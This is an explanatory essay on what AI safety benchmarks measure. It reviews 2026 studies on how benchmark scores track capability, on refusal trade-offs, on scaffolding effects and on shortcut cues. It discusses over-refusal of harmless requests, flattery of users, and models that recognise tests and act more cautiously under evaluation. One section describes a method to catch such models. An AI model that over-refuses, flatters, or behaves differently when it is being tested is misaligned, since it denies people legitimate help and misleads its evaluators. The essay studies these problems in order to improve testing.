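In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

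Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a test of social bias, was often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial launches. A typical question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests, so a company could report progress on bias in its marketing when its model had mostly become better at reasoning.

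Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests with the same purpose, such as measuring refusal, bias or the ability to spot unsafe content, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Whether tests agreed often depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. Tests in which an AI model judged free-form answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were about.

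Good tests can disagree, because safety may have several parts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for those parts in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying quality explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three explained 77%: how strict a model is about refusing, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so an overall safety score that averages them could rate a strict but untruthful model the same as a truthful but lenient one.

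### Rewarding refusal

The easiest way to do well on a test of harmful requests is to refuse more of everything. In the same study, models that scored well on two such tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look suspicious (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off. Microsoft's leaderboard ranks models by their HarmBench results, so it probably rewards strictness as well as good judgement.

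Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful. Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90% and 1%. A safety ranking puts A first. Per 10,000 requests, A answers 0.1 harmful ones and B answers one, but A refuses 999 harmless requests and B only about 100. Choosing A therefore means refusing about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one blocked. That could be a good trade-off if the harmful requests are about nerve agents, and a terrible one if they are about rude jokes.

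Some tests of agents have a similar flaw. R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of the model's alarms that were right with the share of unsafe records it caught. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score would beat five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records solves the problem, because the program then scores only 0.5.

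A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent a harmful task with several steps and scores how much of it the agent completes. An agent that tries and fails therefore does as well as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with weak general knowledge. It was near the bottom at resisting instructions hidden in outside text, and on R-Judge it labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe. Incompetence could well explain its AgentHarm score, though Wang and colleagues didn't show that it does.

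Testing usefulness alongside safety would expose both problems, but 24 of 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents cover only safety, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

### The same model in different software

Most safety benchmarks question the model directly, but deployers usually wrap it in software that splits up tasks, calls tools or checks answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of such software on six leading models. Each model received the same questions directly and through three kinds of software, and 60,112 answers were scored in total. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and wrongly judged refusals.

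The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. Letting them reason in steps with simple tools, or adding a second copy of the model as a critic, lowered that rate by 0.8 points. Splitting each question into parts, answering them separately and combining the results lowered it by 7.3 points.

Part of that fall comes from the test, because most of the questions were multiple choice and the software usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. When Gringras put the options back in a smaller experiment, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost.

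The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table shows how often each model resisted simply agreeing with the user.

| Model | Asked directly | Rank | Task split into parts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 1 | 32.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 2 | 45.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 3 | 30.4% | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 4 | 33.4% | 2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 5 | 29.8% | 5 |

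A deployer that chose Opus because it ranked first and then used it in task-splitting software would have done better on this measure with GPT-5.2. The question format can also change which model scores best. In a separate comparison using 70 questions about flattery, GPT-5.2 did best when the questions were multiple choice and Opus did best when they were open-ended.

Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88. The score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

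Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test, so another team should repeat the work. Leaving Opus out reduced the fall from 7.3 points to 5.6. The study also didn't test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, and that behavior may be more or less sensitive to the surrounding software.

### Passing without seeing the danger

Some benchmarks show a model a picture and a request, and ask whether the situation is safe. For example, keeping a bonfire going is safe in a fire pit but dangerous next to trees. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) checks, for six of these benchmarks, how much of the answer one can guess without looking at the scene.

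In the chat section of the safety benchmark MSSBench, a rule based only on image size was right 82.3% of the time. Under the rule, a scene counted as unsafe if the picture's longer side was over 640 pixels. This matched or beat six of seven commercial models, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. The rule worked because the safe pictures came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones came from the web, where pictures tended to be larger.

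On another benchmark, HoliSafe, the written request alone was nearly enough to tell unsafe cases from safe ones. Without the picture, the best model gave an unsafe case a higher risk score than a safe one 91% of the time. On a third, VSCBench, the written request did not reveal which cases were unsafe, so the flaw is avoidable.

None of this shows that models were cheating. When Barrios and Barrios made all the MSSBench pictures the same size, the two models best at ranking its scenes by risk did almost as well as before. But a developer could train a model on similar material, watch its score rise and mistakenly believe that the model had learned to recognise hazards.

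They also found that recognising a hazard doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one case, a user standing on a railway track asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. Two small models rated this scene as riskier than a similar one photographed from a safe place, but when they answered the question normally, both gave camera settings without mentioning the track.

### What a pass rate leaves out

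Even an accurate test can direct money to the wrong problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks that the makers had defined in advance. For 79%, the main result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they set the thresholds.

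Yu and colleagues suggest at least adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and data from real chatbot conversations. The last column below follows their formula. (For violence and sexual content, the paper gives different results that don't match it.)

| Subject | Requests refused in the test | Real requests per 100,000 | Answered per 100,000 |
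|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the model would answer nearly six times as many requests about sex. A developer also needs to know how severe the harm from each answer could be. One answer that helps someone carry out a massacre could do more harm than all 901 in the last row, and a developer who set the budget by frequency alone would neglect that risk.

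### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could earn an excellent score and still be dangerous in use. Anthropic has said that its newest models suspect a test more often than its other recent models do. This makes a good score less reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to catch models that behave differently under evaluation. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were told to be cautious only on one type of question or after a trigger phrase. The researchers then looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. Their method caught at least 80% of the selectively cautious models, with a threshold that would also flag 10% of normal models.

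That makes the method useful for deciding which models to investigate, but not for accusing anyone. If five of 100 models were hiding something, it would flag about four of them, along with nine or ten that were not. It also misses a model that is extra cautious on every question, unless the tester has an earlier result to compare against. The models tested were following a crude instruction, so one that had learned in training to hide its behaviour might be much harder to catch.

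### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

Supporters of shared tests can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an imperfect common test is better than letting each company choose its own. Many of the critics seem to agree. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks can reveal vulnerabilities, and Desai and colleagues say they want to strengthen safety testing, not give anyone a reason to abandon it.

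Some of the evidence supports safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench come from different teams, yet their results had a correlation of 0.89. Wang and colleagues found that models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. So these tests do measure how readily a model goes along with harmful requests.

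The argument for safety tests is much stronger when they are used to find faults than when they are used to rank companies. If a test gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model's engineers have found a real problem, whatever else the test misses. A ranking is useful only if differences in scores reflect differences in safety, and they often don't. A bad ranking can be worse than none if it draws researchers away from more important work that nobody scores.

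### Proposed repairs

#### Hidden and renewed questions

Neither secrecy nor tune-before-test fixes a test that measures the wrong thing. Even if the MSSBench pictures had been secret, the unsafe ones would still have been larger than the safe ones.

Renewing a benchmark's questions helps when the leading models' scores have bunched together at the top, but perhaps not for long. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 AI benchmarks in which scores had bunched together on 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' statistical method estimates how difficult each question is, which puts models that answered different questions on one scale. The method could therefore keep scores comparable after a renewal, but testers would need to keep some old questions in each new version to link it to the previous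 one.

#### Independent testers

An outside tester can stop a company from choosing the most flattering settings, but can't make a bad test reliable. Gringras found that counting refusals by keyword search, instead of having an AI model judge the answers, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five secondary findings. Testers should therefore publish their scoring rules and ideally check them against human judgement.

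They would also do more good by testing finished products than bare models. There are many combinations of model and software, but each test could be inexpensive. For several benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's full score from about ten well-chosen questions, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. A deployer could afford to run such a test on its own product. However, ten questions won't find a rare but disastrous failure, and a test that short would be easy to memorise if it leaked.

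#### Several measures in place of one rank

More leaderboards could list refusals of harmless requests, as Fortress does, and add a separate column for truthfulness. This is probably the most useful and the easiest of the repairs. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, likewise recommend reporting capability, safe behaviour and openness separately.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each benchmark's correlation with capability, so that readers can see which improvements a developer would have made anyway. This correlation is now fairly easy to check, because Desai and colleagues have published their results for all 53 models and the maker of a new test could run it on some of those models.

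Six columns are harder to read than a single grade, and few buyers will study them. Restaurant customers in Los Angeles responded to a single letter in the window. Companies could also advertise whichever column they lead. A leaderboard might reduce both problems by grading each model on its worst column, which would also give developers a reason to work on their weakest area.

#### Minimum standards in place of rankings

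A minimum standard would spare developers costly competition over small differences in rank, but the test's accuracy near the pass mark would matter even more. In Gringras's comparison of question formats, all five models would have failed a 97% pass mark on BBQ when the questions were multiple choice and passed it when they were open-ended. A regulator would have to specify the format, scoring and surrounding software as well as the pass mark.

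FAR.AI's proposed standard avoids much of this by requiring particular defences instead of a score, though someone would have to update the list of defences as attackers adapted. The standard couldn't cover hidden intentions until someone found a defence against them that was worth requiring.

A regulator could encourage companies to do more than the minimum by publishing the detailed results of every model that passes, so that careful developers could still show customers how far they had exceeded it.
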